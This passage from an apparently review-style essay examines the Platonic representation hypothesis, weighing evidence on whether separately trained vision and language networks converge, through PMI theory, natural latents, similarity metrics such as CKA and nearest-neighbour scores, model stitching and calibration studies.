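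This argument has a gap, because a perfect learner of this kind may not exist. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if co-occurrence is smooth enough, but their condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. This excludes even a world where dawn and the morning star tend to appear together. They call the condition somewhat strict and think it can probably be relaxed, but it can't simply be dropped. In a world of alternating ticks and tocks, with "nearby" meaning at most one step away, a tick occurs near a tock more often than near a tick. The learner would need lists for tick and tock whose dot product with each other is larger than either list's dot product with itself, which is impossible.

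Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise several practical difficulties. PMI may differ from one training set to another. A representation of a few thousand numbers could reproduce a PMI table for billions of items only if the table were highly compressible, and they know of no evidence that it is. Many contrastive systems also learn a scaling factor for their scores, which changes the best solution. PMI's relevance to language models and many image networks is less clear, because they don't train on the contrastive task.

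In the alternative model proposed by Bangachev and colleagues, each thing has a few attributes from a very long list, and a network represents it approximately as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute. Strong networks would then agree on near neighbours, which share many attributes, but differ on larger distances because they weight the attributes differently. This fits the results of Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that after a correction for network size, agreement on near neighbours largely remains while agreement on overall geometry largely disappears. But Bangachev and colleagues take the list of attributes as given, much as Aaronson and colleagues took their list of features.

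### A test with colours

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists already have a colour space, CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models trained only on text had learned anything like this map. They placed 18 common colour words in CIELAB, each at the average position of the colour samples that 51 people had given that name. They then put the words into identical sentences about objects such as skirts and fans, and compared the similarities between the words in the models with those in CIELAB.

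The scores are Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.24 in its best layer, so about 62% of comparisons came out in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. Four smaller versions of BERT scored between 0.08 and 0.16, and the scores mostly rose with size. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

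The agreement was mostly coarse. Violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender and pink in both tables, but the order of colours within such clusters did not consistently match. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "red" in "Red Army", fitted the map less well, presumably because they do not describe how something looks in those phrases.

Huh and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 colour words and added images. They sampled pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart from a large set of small photographs, calculated the PMI of each pair of colours, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI lay close together. The layout roughly resembled CIELAB, as did the layouts from two language models. The resemblance is striking because a table of counts doesn't record which colours look alike.

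The colour study by Huh and colleagues tests only part of the theory. They calculated the pixel layout directly from PMI instead of training a contrastive network on images, and they compared the layouts by eye after rotating and rescaling them to fit. Human vision also affected both the text and the images. People wrote the text, and digital photographs record red, green and blue because those three suit human eyes. A bee, which sees ultraviolet, might arrange the same flowers differently. The study therefore supports the view that colour similarity is natural for the data, but it can't show that it is natural in the world.

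### Who decides what counts as one event?

The derivation defines PMI between events, so someone has to choose what counts as an event. Ancient Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognized them as one object, the planet Venus. The table below shows what happens when two observers divide the same sky into events differently. Dawn has probability 0.2, as before, and the other probabilities are invented.

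| Event | Probability | Joint probability with dawn | PMI with dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning star | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Evening star | 0.2 | 0.01 | −1.39 |
| Venus (both merged) | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Morning star, even dates only | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

An observer who treats the morning star and the evening star as separate objects finds the first strongly associated with dawn and the second strongly dissociated from it. An observer who treats them as one object finds a weak association. Two perfect learners would therefore have different similarities even though they agree on every fact. Splitting a category makes no difference when its parts behave alike, as with even and odd dates, because it halves both probabilities in the ratio that measures association and leaves the ratio unchanged.

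The derivation does not solve Goodman's riddle, for a similar reason. Suppose a learner records whether each stone is green or blue and whether anyone examined it before *t*. The four possible combinations are the same whether we describe them with "green" and "blue" or with "grue" and "bleen", so both vocabularies give the same PMI table. They differ only once the learner merges the four combinations into two, and the derivation gives no reason to merge them into green and blue rather than grue and bleen.

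A learner would still have to choose how to group events if the derivation started from the finest possible division, in which every complete state of the world is a separate event. Such events would hardly ever recur, so the learner couldn't estimate their probabilities by counting without treating some different events as alike.

In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) tries to have the learner work out the grouping itself. The learner assigns each new piece of experience to the concept that allows the shortest description, so boundaries can move, split or merge as experience accumulates. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long record of experience. But the clause that distinguishes "grue" from "green" is short, so a fixed amount could easily be enough to change which of the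 two has the shorter description.

The assumption that observations correspond one-to-one with events fails for a closely related reason. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The caption "a bright star at the horizon" fits both the morning star and the evening star, so it merges two events that a photograph showing a clock would distinguish. A text learner would then get a single PMI of 0.32 where an image learner gets two values, 0.92 and −1.39. Random variation matters less. If a photographer sometimes tilts the camera at random, the tilted and level photographs each have the same PMI with other events as the scene itself.

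Huh and colleagues expect that the poorer source will match the richer one only up to a limit set by the information they share. In a preliminary test, longer captions brought language models and vision networks closer together. The amendment is sensible, but it replaces a single endpoint for all learners with a separate limit for each pair of sources.

### Natural latents

It may be more realistic to expect agreement on only some concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure that another's concepts contain its own. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with quite different *latent variables*, which are quantities a learner infers but doesn't observe.

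Alice's latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

where Λ is the latent. The second is redundancy, which requires that one can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box comes close to meeting both. A measurement of any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk tell us almost nothing about those in a distant one.

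Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it consists of information that the two share, and Bob's latent must contain all the information they share. Alice's latent must be recoverable from each variable for this guarantee to hold, because Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his latent. If both learners use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

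The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch is usually enough to infer the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can infer the first majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

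This approach improves on the PMI derivation because X₁ and X₂ don't have to contain the same information. They could be a photograph and a rather uninformative caption, and the theorem would apply to any concept that met both conditions. But exact natural latents exist only when X₁ and X₂ determine some common value and are otherwise independent, and often not even an approximate one exists.

Whether species satisfies mediation also depends on what X₁ and X₂ are. Let X₁ be a beetle's wing cases and X₂ its DNA. A specialist might identify the species from either, but if both also reveal the beetle's sex, species alone does not satisfy mediation. Now let X₁ and X₂ be two beetles caught independently from the same unknown species. The sex of one gives no information about the sex of the other, so species may satisfy it.

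Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and on what to predict. Speakers of "green" and "grue" don't meet the second requirement, because they disagree about what colour the first emerald after *t* will be. The theorem therefore doesn't cover translation between them.

Even then, Bob's latent may contain far more information than Alice's, and hers may be hard to compute from his. Two networks could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still have very different tables of distances. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, because these are the most compact variables that satisfy mediation. That is plausible, but they don't prove it, and researchers would have to look for such variables inside trained networks.

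### Agreement about what?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if networks do converge, this would not establish what the networks represent. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state of a brain or a network occurs whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it represents that, the horse causes no error.

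Comparing networks can't show whether a network that responds to badly lit horses as it does to dogs is mistaking the horses for dogs or correctly representing the category "dog or badly lit horse". If two networks both respond this way, their tables of distances match perfectly in either case.

One influential view in philosophy is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the original versions, functions come from evolution, which would leave networks without any. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and feedback as well. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what the later parts of a network do with a state and how this contributes to success. For example, if later layers use the state to produce the label "dog", and training penalized that label for horses, then it is an error when a badly lit horse activates the state.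 But then the people who wrote the labels helped determine what the state represents, so it would be unsurprising if the category were a human one.

Landau and Keren also treat the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of the disjunction problem, but this connection seems weak. Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks get inflated similarity scores, which would be a statistical fault even if everyone agreed on what the networks represented. The disjunction problem would also remain if the scores were perfect.

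Landau and Keren accept a weaker form of convergence, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Huh and colleagues come close to this claim when they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Even the weaker claim needs more detail before anyone can test it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that one must specify what is being compared, on which inputs, and which differences don't matter.

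A modest version of the hypothesis is that capable networks trained on large, overlapping datasets about the same world tend to agree about which items are near neighbours, at least for inputs like their training data. They could agree even on categories that are natural only in the data, such as one that groups fish with the hands holding them in anglers' photographs.

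## Comparing networks of the same kind with one another

Researchers had been finding similarities between separately trained networks for about ten years before Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis to explain them. How similar two networks look depends on the method of comparison, and two common scores can lead to nearly opposite conclusions about the same pair.

### Near neighbours and whole tables

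The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* measures how many near neighbours two networks have in common. For each item, one lists its *k* nearest neighbours in each network's space, counts the items that appear on both lists, and divides by *k*. The score is the average over all *n* items:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |S₁(*i*) ∩ S₂(*i*)| / *k*

where S₁(*i*) and S₂(*i*) are the two lists for item *i*. With *k* = 10, a score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, on average. That sounds low, but in a set of 1,000 items two unrelated networks would score only about 0.01.

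*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole tables of similarities. Each entry is the dot product of two items' lists of numbers, after subtracting each unit's average. CKA is then the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long list:

CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ* L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² × Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²)

where K and L are the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to overall scale. Because the formula multiplies and squares the entries, the largest ones count for most.

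For example, suppose two networks process 100 birds and 100 tools. Both have a strong feature that equals 10 for every bird and −10 for every tool, so its variance is 100. Each network also has ten weak features with a variance of 1, which are unrelated to the other network's weak features. CKA is then about 100² / (100² + 10), or 0.999. But a robin's ten nearest neighbours are all birds, and the weak features determine which birds. The two networks will share only about one of those ten neighbours, which gives a score of 0.10, compared with 0.05 by chance. The score is above chance only because both networks separate birds from tools.

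Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards agreement, even among networks of the same kind. They then chose the nearest-neighbour score, arguing that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is sensible, but because they chose the score after seeing the CKA result, the trend they report is best read as a claim about near neighbours only.

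### Joining two networks together

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced a different test, now called *model stitching*. The experimenter attaches the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer, and trains only that layer. If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the second network, the early layers must supply the information the later ones use, up to a simple transformation. Huh and colleagues report that this worked for a network trained to recognize objects and another trained to recognize scenes, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

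In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) tested whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. They called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike. They used stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained connecting layer. Stitching together image networks that had started from different random weights raised the error rate by at most about 3 percentage points, and stitching self-supervised networks to networks trained with labels raised it by at most about 5. Layers from an untrained network did much worse, so the connecting layer alone could not account for the results.

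Bansal and colleagues also trained a network only to tell animals from objects. They stitched its early layers to a network that distinguishes ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The first half of its layers worked as well as those of a network trained on all ten classes. The first network had therefore learned more about the pictures than its two labels required, which is some evidence that the early features are natural for the data. The later layers, where one would expect to find categories such as "dog", depended more on the training.

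Stitching is a lenient test of whether two networks sort things alike, because a connecting layer can undo a rescaling like the one that brought the robin and the hammer closer together. In one of the comparisons by Bansal and colleagues, stitching never lowered accuracy by more than 3 points, although CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer. They see this as an advantage of stitching, because adding a thousand random numbers to a representation would lower CKA without affecting anything a later layer uses. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to reuse layers, but less helpful here, because a network's distances show how it groups things. The hybrids also had to predict labels that people chose, so these experiments could miss any difference that those labels don't depend on.

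### Matching single units

Another approach is to look for individual units that respond to the same things in different networks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) found such units across a range of vision networks.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted these units in networks of very different sizes. They gave two networks the same inputs, about 10 million pieces of text or 50,000 images, and correlated the activity of every unit in one with every unit in the other. A pair counted as a match if each unit's activity correlated most strongly with the other's.

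The number of matches grew as a power of the number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units had only about three to five times as many matches, so matched units made up a smaller share of larger networks. This held for language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters and for vision networks trained in several ways. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number of matches did not rise systematically with network size.

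This is good evidence that training leads different networks to some of the same features. But as networks grow, the unmatched units increase faster than the matched ones, which complicates the idea that larger networks are more alike. To explain this, Dravid and colleagues suppose that the most useful features each have their own unit, while less useful ones share units in combinations that differ from network to network. If so, the method could miss many features that two networks have in common. It could also count some weak matches, since a unit's best match may not be close.

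The matched units in larger networks responded more selectively, and more of them specialized in areas such as computer code and mathematics. People invented programming languages, so a programming language isn't a natural category just because many networks have a unit for it.

### Do better networks agree more?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks to see whether more capable networks are more alike. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each network solved, where solving a task meant scoring at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They grouped the networks by the number of tasks solved and calculated the average nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that solved more tasks were more like one another.

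The mix of networks makes this result harder to interpret. Sixty of the 78 were convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, and all sixty had been trained contrastively. Another seventeen were transformers, the design behind most language models, and the last was an untrained convolutional network. The sixty trained convolutional networks differed mainly in their training images. Some were trained on ordinary photographs, but many were trained on synthetic images, such as patterns generated by a computer program. The networks trained on synthetic images probably did worse on the tasks, and their training images also differed greatly from one network to another. Networks trained on ordinary photographs would therefore be both more capable and more alike, even if capability did nothing to produce agreement.

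A more convincing test would vary capability while keeping the training images the same. Bansal and colleagues came closer by varying the width of networks trained on one dataset. Stitching layers from a wider network into a narrower one improved the narrower network, but layers from the narrower network did not improve the wider one. This fits the view that stronger networks learn better versions of the same features, although it is weak evidence about networks trained on different data.

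### Translation without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to line up different text-embedding models, which represent a whole passage as one list of numbers. If two models arrange passages in the same shape, it should be possible to translate between them without knowing which point in one corresponds to which point in the other, just as two maps of the same country can be lined up by the coastline without place names.

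Researchers trained a translator on one model's representations of a million passages and another model's representations of a million different passages. A second network learned to tell translated representations from genuine ones, while the translator learned to make them indistinguishable. The translator also had to preserve similarities between passages, and a representation translated there and back had to end up close to the original.

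For pairs of models built on different pretrained networks, a translated passage was closest to its true counterpart, among 8,192 candidates, 82% to 100% of the time. This is stronger evidence than stitching provides, because the translator was not trained on matched pairs. It probably could not have succeeded unless the two models arranged the passages in much the same way.

However, this success was limited to text fairly similar to the training passages, which all came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy for the same pairs of models fell to between 1% and 60%. When one of the two models was CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, accuracy on the original kind of text ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs. For one pair of models, removing any main part of the training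 procedure reduced accuracy from 91% to almost zero.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, had less success with a different method. Training without pairs made the overall distributions match but failed to recover which items corresponded. Pairing just 1% of the data was enough to fix this. This suggests that the shared shape is often not enough to match items without a few known pairs, though it doesn't refute the earlier result.

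### Agreement in failure, and before training

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models agreed more on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. One might expect the reverse if networks agree because they have learned something true. The study gave 800 problems to models from eight families. Across 14 of the models, CKA averaged 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most four could solve, and 0.830 on the easy ones, which at least ten could solve. The nearest-neighbour score was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584.

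The pattern was clear for questions about science and common misconceptions, but almost absent for everyday common sense. It reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

A model can also represent a question well and still answer it wrongly. Usama and Chang found much higher CKA between models in the layers before a model's correctness became detectable (0.875) than in the layers after it (0.274). The models may represent the questions similarly but process them differently in later layers. This is compatible with a shared way of categorizing inputs, but a high similarity score does not show that the models are correct.

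Their comparison with untrained networks is more troubling for the hypothesis. Before training, the connection strengths are random, so any similarity between networks must come from their inputs and design. Untrained networks still tend to give similar inputs similar representations, so two of them can agree without having learned anything. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) made the same comparison for one pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and got a different result for near neighbours.

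| Networks compared | Score | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| 14 language models | Mutual nearest-neighbour | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | Mutual nearest-neighbour | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the very low CKA of the trained pair to a few units with extremely large values. This is plausible, because such units can dominate CKA, as the bird-and-tool feature did in the example above. If they differ between the two networks, they will hide agreement among the other units. But this doesn't explain why Usama and Chang also found higher nearest-neighbour scores before training. The two studies compared different representations, one taken at the last word of a problem and the other averaged over the words of short phrases.

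So training doesn't always make networks less alike. The experiments with stitching and matched units also found that trained networks have far more in common than untrained ones. But a raw score of 0.8 or 0.9 is not evidence of learned agreement unless we know what untrained networks of the same design would score on the same inputs.

### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with effectively identical outputs. Each network was tiny and drew a single picture by taking the position of each pixel and producing its colour. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and the program made new ones from them through small random changes. For the other set, the researchers gave networks of the same layout random connection strengths and trained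 them in the usual way to reproduce the Picbreeder images.

Both networks drew the same picture of a skull. The bred network represented the left and right sides together from an early layer, and changing a single connection could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The network trained in the usual way built the picture from irregular patterns, with symmetry appearing only in its last layer, and changing one of its connections only distorted the picture.

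Kumar and colleagues studied only three images in this way, and they acknowledge that large networks may behave differently. Their comparison shows that two networks can behave identically on every possible input without having the same internal organization, but it doesn't show that two networks trained by the usual method would differ from each other. The bred network, which came from human choices and a different search method, was the one with parts corresponding to a mouth and eyes. If the usual training method leads networks to similar representations, we may learn more from that similarity about the method than about skulls.

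### Why agreement is not independent testimony

Agreement among networks is weaker evidence that a category marks a real division among things when the networks learned it from the same source, as they often do. Suppose a network has a 90% chance of learning a category if it marks a real division, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If ten networks learn the category, the evidence favours a real division by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1 if they learned it independently, but by only 3 to 1 if they all picked it up from the same captions.

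Some of the shared causes are easy to see. Three of the models in the translation study by Jha and colleagues were built on the same pretrained language model, BERT, so it is not surprising that passages could be matched across these three at least 99% of the time without any translation.

Shared design can have a similar effect. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. The predicting networks shared a design but received their images through different vision networks. Systems that used transformers for vision generally became more similar to a reference network, which also used one, but the system that used a convolutional network did not. The convolutional system was also usually worse at the tasks. In the maze, however,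 it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based systems, and still had the lowest similarity. Design is therefore a likely cause, although the vision networks also differed in how they had been trained.

Researchers' choices are another common cause of similarity between networks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, and that they favour designs that run well on available hardware. Networks that sorted the world in some useful but unfamiliar way might never have been published, so a comparison of published models would miss them.

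Agreement is still useful evidence, because when networks with different designs and training goals agree, neither the design nor the goal can be the whole explanation. To find the explanation, researchers need to vary one shared cause at a time. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this for tasks by keeping the data the same and changing how they are labelled. If two networks still group dogs together when neither was given a label for dogs, the labels can't be the reason, but the photographs they were trained on could be.

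## Comparing image networks with text networks

When researchers compare two vision networks, they show both the same photographs, so some of the agreement may come from the inputs, as it does in untrained networks. An image network and a language model share no inputs. The image network receives a photograph of a lighthouse as a grid of pixels, while the language model receives the words "a lighthouse at dusk". If both place the lighthouse closer to a harbour than to a sandwich, the agreement must come from something that photographs and sentences both convey. Comparing networks that take different types of input, known as *cross-modal* comparison, is therefore the strongest test of convergence.

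The test doesn't rule out every shared cause. People took the photographs and wrote the sentences, and photographers and caption writers probably both care more about a lighthouse than the gravel in front of it. The choice of networks also matters, because CLIP learned from captions, which makes its agreement with a language model less surprising. DINOv2, a vision network that learned without captions or labels, provides a cleaner test.

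### 1,024 pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the pictures through a vision network and the captions through a language model, counting each picture and its caption as one item. They then compared the networks with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, using each item's ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10).

Nobody knew in advance which layers of a vision network and a language model would match best, so Huh and colleagues calculated the score for every such pair and reported the highest.

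Language models that predicted web text more accurately matched the vision networks more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision networks also matched the language models more closely. CLIP matched them more closely than networks trained on pictures alone, but less closely after further training to classify labelled pictures. The language models that best matched DINOv2 were also better at common-sense questions and school mathematics, although this may only mean that stronger models do better on most measures.

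The scores reached about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

### Correcting for width and depth

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, and Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons for this. One is width, the number of numbers in a representation. Suppose two networks each scatter *n* items at random over *d* dimensions, so that the two arrangements have nothing to do with each other. In a space with many dimensions, random arrows are nearly at right angles. An item's similarity to any other item is then small compared with its similarity to itself, so the diagonal entries dominate both tables, and these match. CKA comes out at about

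*d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. When the number of dimensions *d* is much smaller than the number of items *n*, it is close to *d*/*n*. Real networks vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers these figures, but they still rise with the number of dimensions. The nearest-neighbour score for *k* neighbours has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 here, whatever the number of dimensions.

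The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. A vision network with 12 layers forms 384 pairs with a 32-layer language model and 960 with an 80-layer one. The highest of 960 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 384.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with a shuffling test. They reassigned the captions to the pictures at random, so that the lighthouse might get the caption for the sandwich, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search over layers. Shuffling leaves each network's own arrangement intact but destroys any real correspondence between the two. After many shuffles, they found the threshold *τ* that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

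(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

where *s* is the original score, and it is zero if *s* is below *τ*. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this test to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA limited to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were.

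Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on the same neighbours for each input. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same distances between inputs must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

### Enlarging the pool to 15 million

In a set of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. If one picture shows a sports car and the set contains only a dozen other vehicles, both networks may choose vehicles because nothing closer is available. In a much larger set, the networks could reasonably choose different neighbors. A vision network might find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model might find captions about the same make of car.

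In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items and searching for their neighbours in larger pools. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million pairs from the web, and the score with *k* = 1 fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, since ten items out of 15 million is less than one in a million. But most of the surviving matches shown in the paper are near-duplicates, such as slightly different crops of the same picture.

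Agreement fell much less between networks with the same type of input. As the pool grew to a million, two sizes of OpenLLaMA still agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 35% to 45% of the time. These are easy comparisons because each pair comes from one family with similar training. DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned in different ways, agreed less, but their score was also much more stable than the image-text score.

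The image-text score stayed stable as the pool grew if *k* grew with it, so that each list always contained the nearest 1% of items. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment measured agreement about fairly broad neighbourhoods. In a pool of a million pairs, the score improved with language-model quality for the nearest 1% but not for the nearest ten items. Koepke and colleagues make the same point about the calibrated results of Gröger and colleagues, who also used ten neighbours out of 1,024. The "local" agreement that survived calibration is therefore agreement about the nearest 1%.

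The nearest-neighbour score can fall without two networks becoming less alike. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures per caption from one to 12. The score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. A picture's nearest neighbours were now often other pictures with the same caption, whereas a caption's nearest neighbours were captions for something else. Real collections contain many pictures that share a caption, such as the 2,361 pictures captioned "Town hall" in the Wikipedia collection.

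Koepke and colleagues removed duplicate captions before the large-pool test, but a million captions probably still include many with nearly the same meaning, which could explain some of the fall in the score. These similar captions probably can't explain most of the fall, because the score also fell when the researchers replaced the Wikipedia captions with individual descriptions of about 500 words.

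### Do newer language models agree more?

If stronger language models are converging with vision networks, recent ones should continue the original trend. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, and tested how well it predicted the scores of 36 newer ones. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the newer models' average score, and negative for predictions worse than that.

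Whether the trend continued depended on the measure of a language model's ability. R² was 0.30 for tests of common sense and 0.49 for text prediction, so the trend partly continued. For science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, so the trend did not hold. Models that were stronger on these tests than any of the original 19 did not agree more with DINOv2. Further training to follow instructions does not explain this, since the trend also failed for new models without that training.

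Poor captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does continue for newer models when the captions are clean and informative. This is plausible, because no language model can learn much about a particular building from the caption "Town hall".

Training data can also matter more than size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text network with only 109 million parameters that learned from the texts accompanying 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 for agreement with vision networks, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. The smaller network also had a different training task, so the data may not fully explain the difference. But if training on text written to go with pictures brings a text network closer to vision networks,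 then some of the agreement comes from people's choices about what to say about each picture.

### What image and text networks share

To find out what the networks have in common, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into classes. They had Google's Gemini, a model that accepts images, describe each photograph at several lengths, then ran the descriptions through twelve language models. They also measured how well vision networks agreed with one another on the same photographs, and treated this as the upper limit for agreement between vision and language networks.

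Agreement between DINOv2 and the language models reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling in CKA, but only 51% to 58% in RSA. Networks that share only a few broad contrasts can score high in CKA, as in the example of birds and tools, but RSA depends on the rank of every distance.

Another test supports this explanation. Koepke and colleagues rebuilt each representation from only its largest directions of variation, adding one at a time. The RSA score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The score barely fell for a pair of vision networks or a pair of language models, so the smaller directions aren't just noise. They contain fine structure that is consistent within each type of network but differs between the two types.

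However, the networks also share structure within classes. Their agreement about which photographs in a single class were most alike reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling, much closer than their agreement across the whole set. With 1,000 classes of equal size, about 99.9% of pairs consist of photographs from different classes, so the low overall score mostly reflects comparisons such as whether a particular teapot is closer to a particular lizard or to a particular truck. Averaging the photographs in each class raised the image-text score to 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. The image and text networks arrange whole classes fairly similarly, but they disagree more about how individual photographs relate to members of other classes.

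Agreement rose with description length but levelled off by 100 to 250 words, even though the longest descriptions had more than 1,000. Gemini learned from images, so its descriptions may have passed on some of the way a vision network sorts things. That should have increased agreement, which makes the remaining gap more convincing.

Koepke and colleagues compare the two types of network to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it. A tick and a bat in the same wood, for example, respond to different things. A language model's *Umwelt* consists of what people have written. A caption with the word "lighthouse" gives the language model a human category directly, whereas DINOv2 has to group lighthouses by their appearance. The two types of network still broadly agree, which is good evidence that many human nouns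 refer to things that also look alike in photographs. Such categories are natural for both the text and the image data, but people selected both the words and the photographs.

### Is the overall arrangement converging too?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues challenged the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. They pointed out that Gröger and colleagues had compared measures that differ in two ways. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the trend disappeared under CKA.

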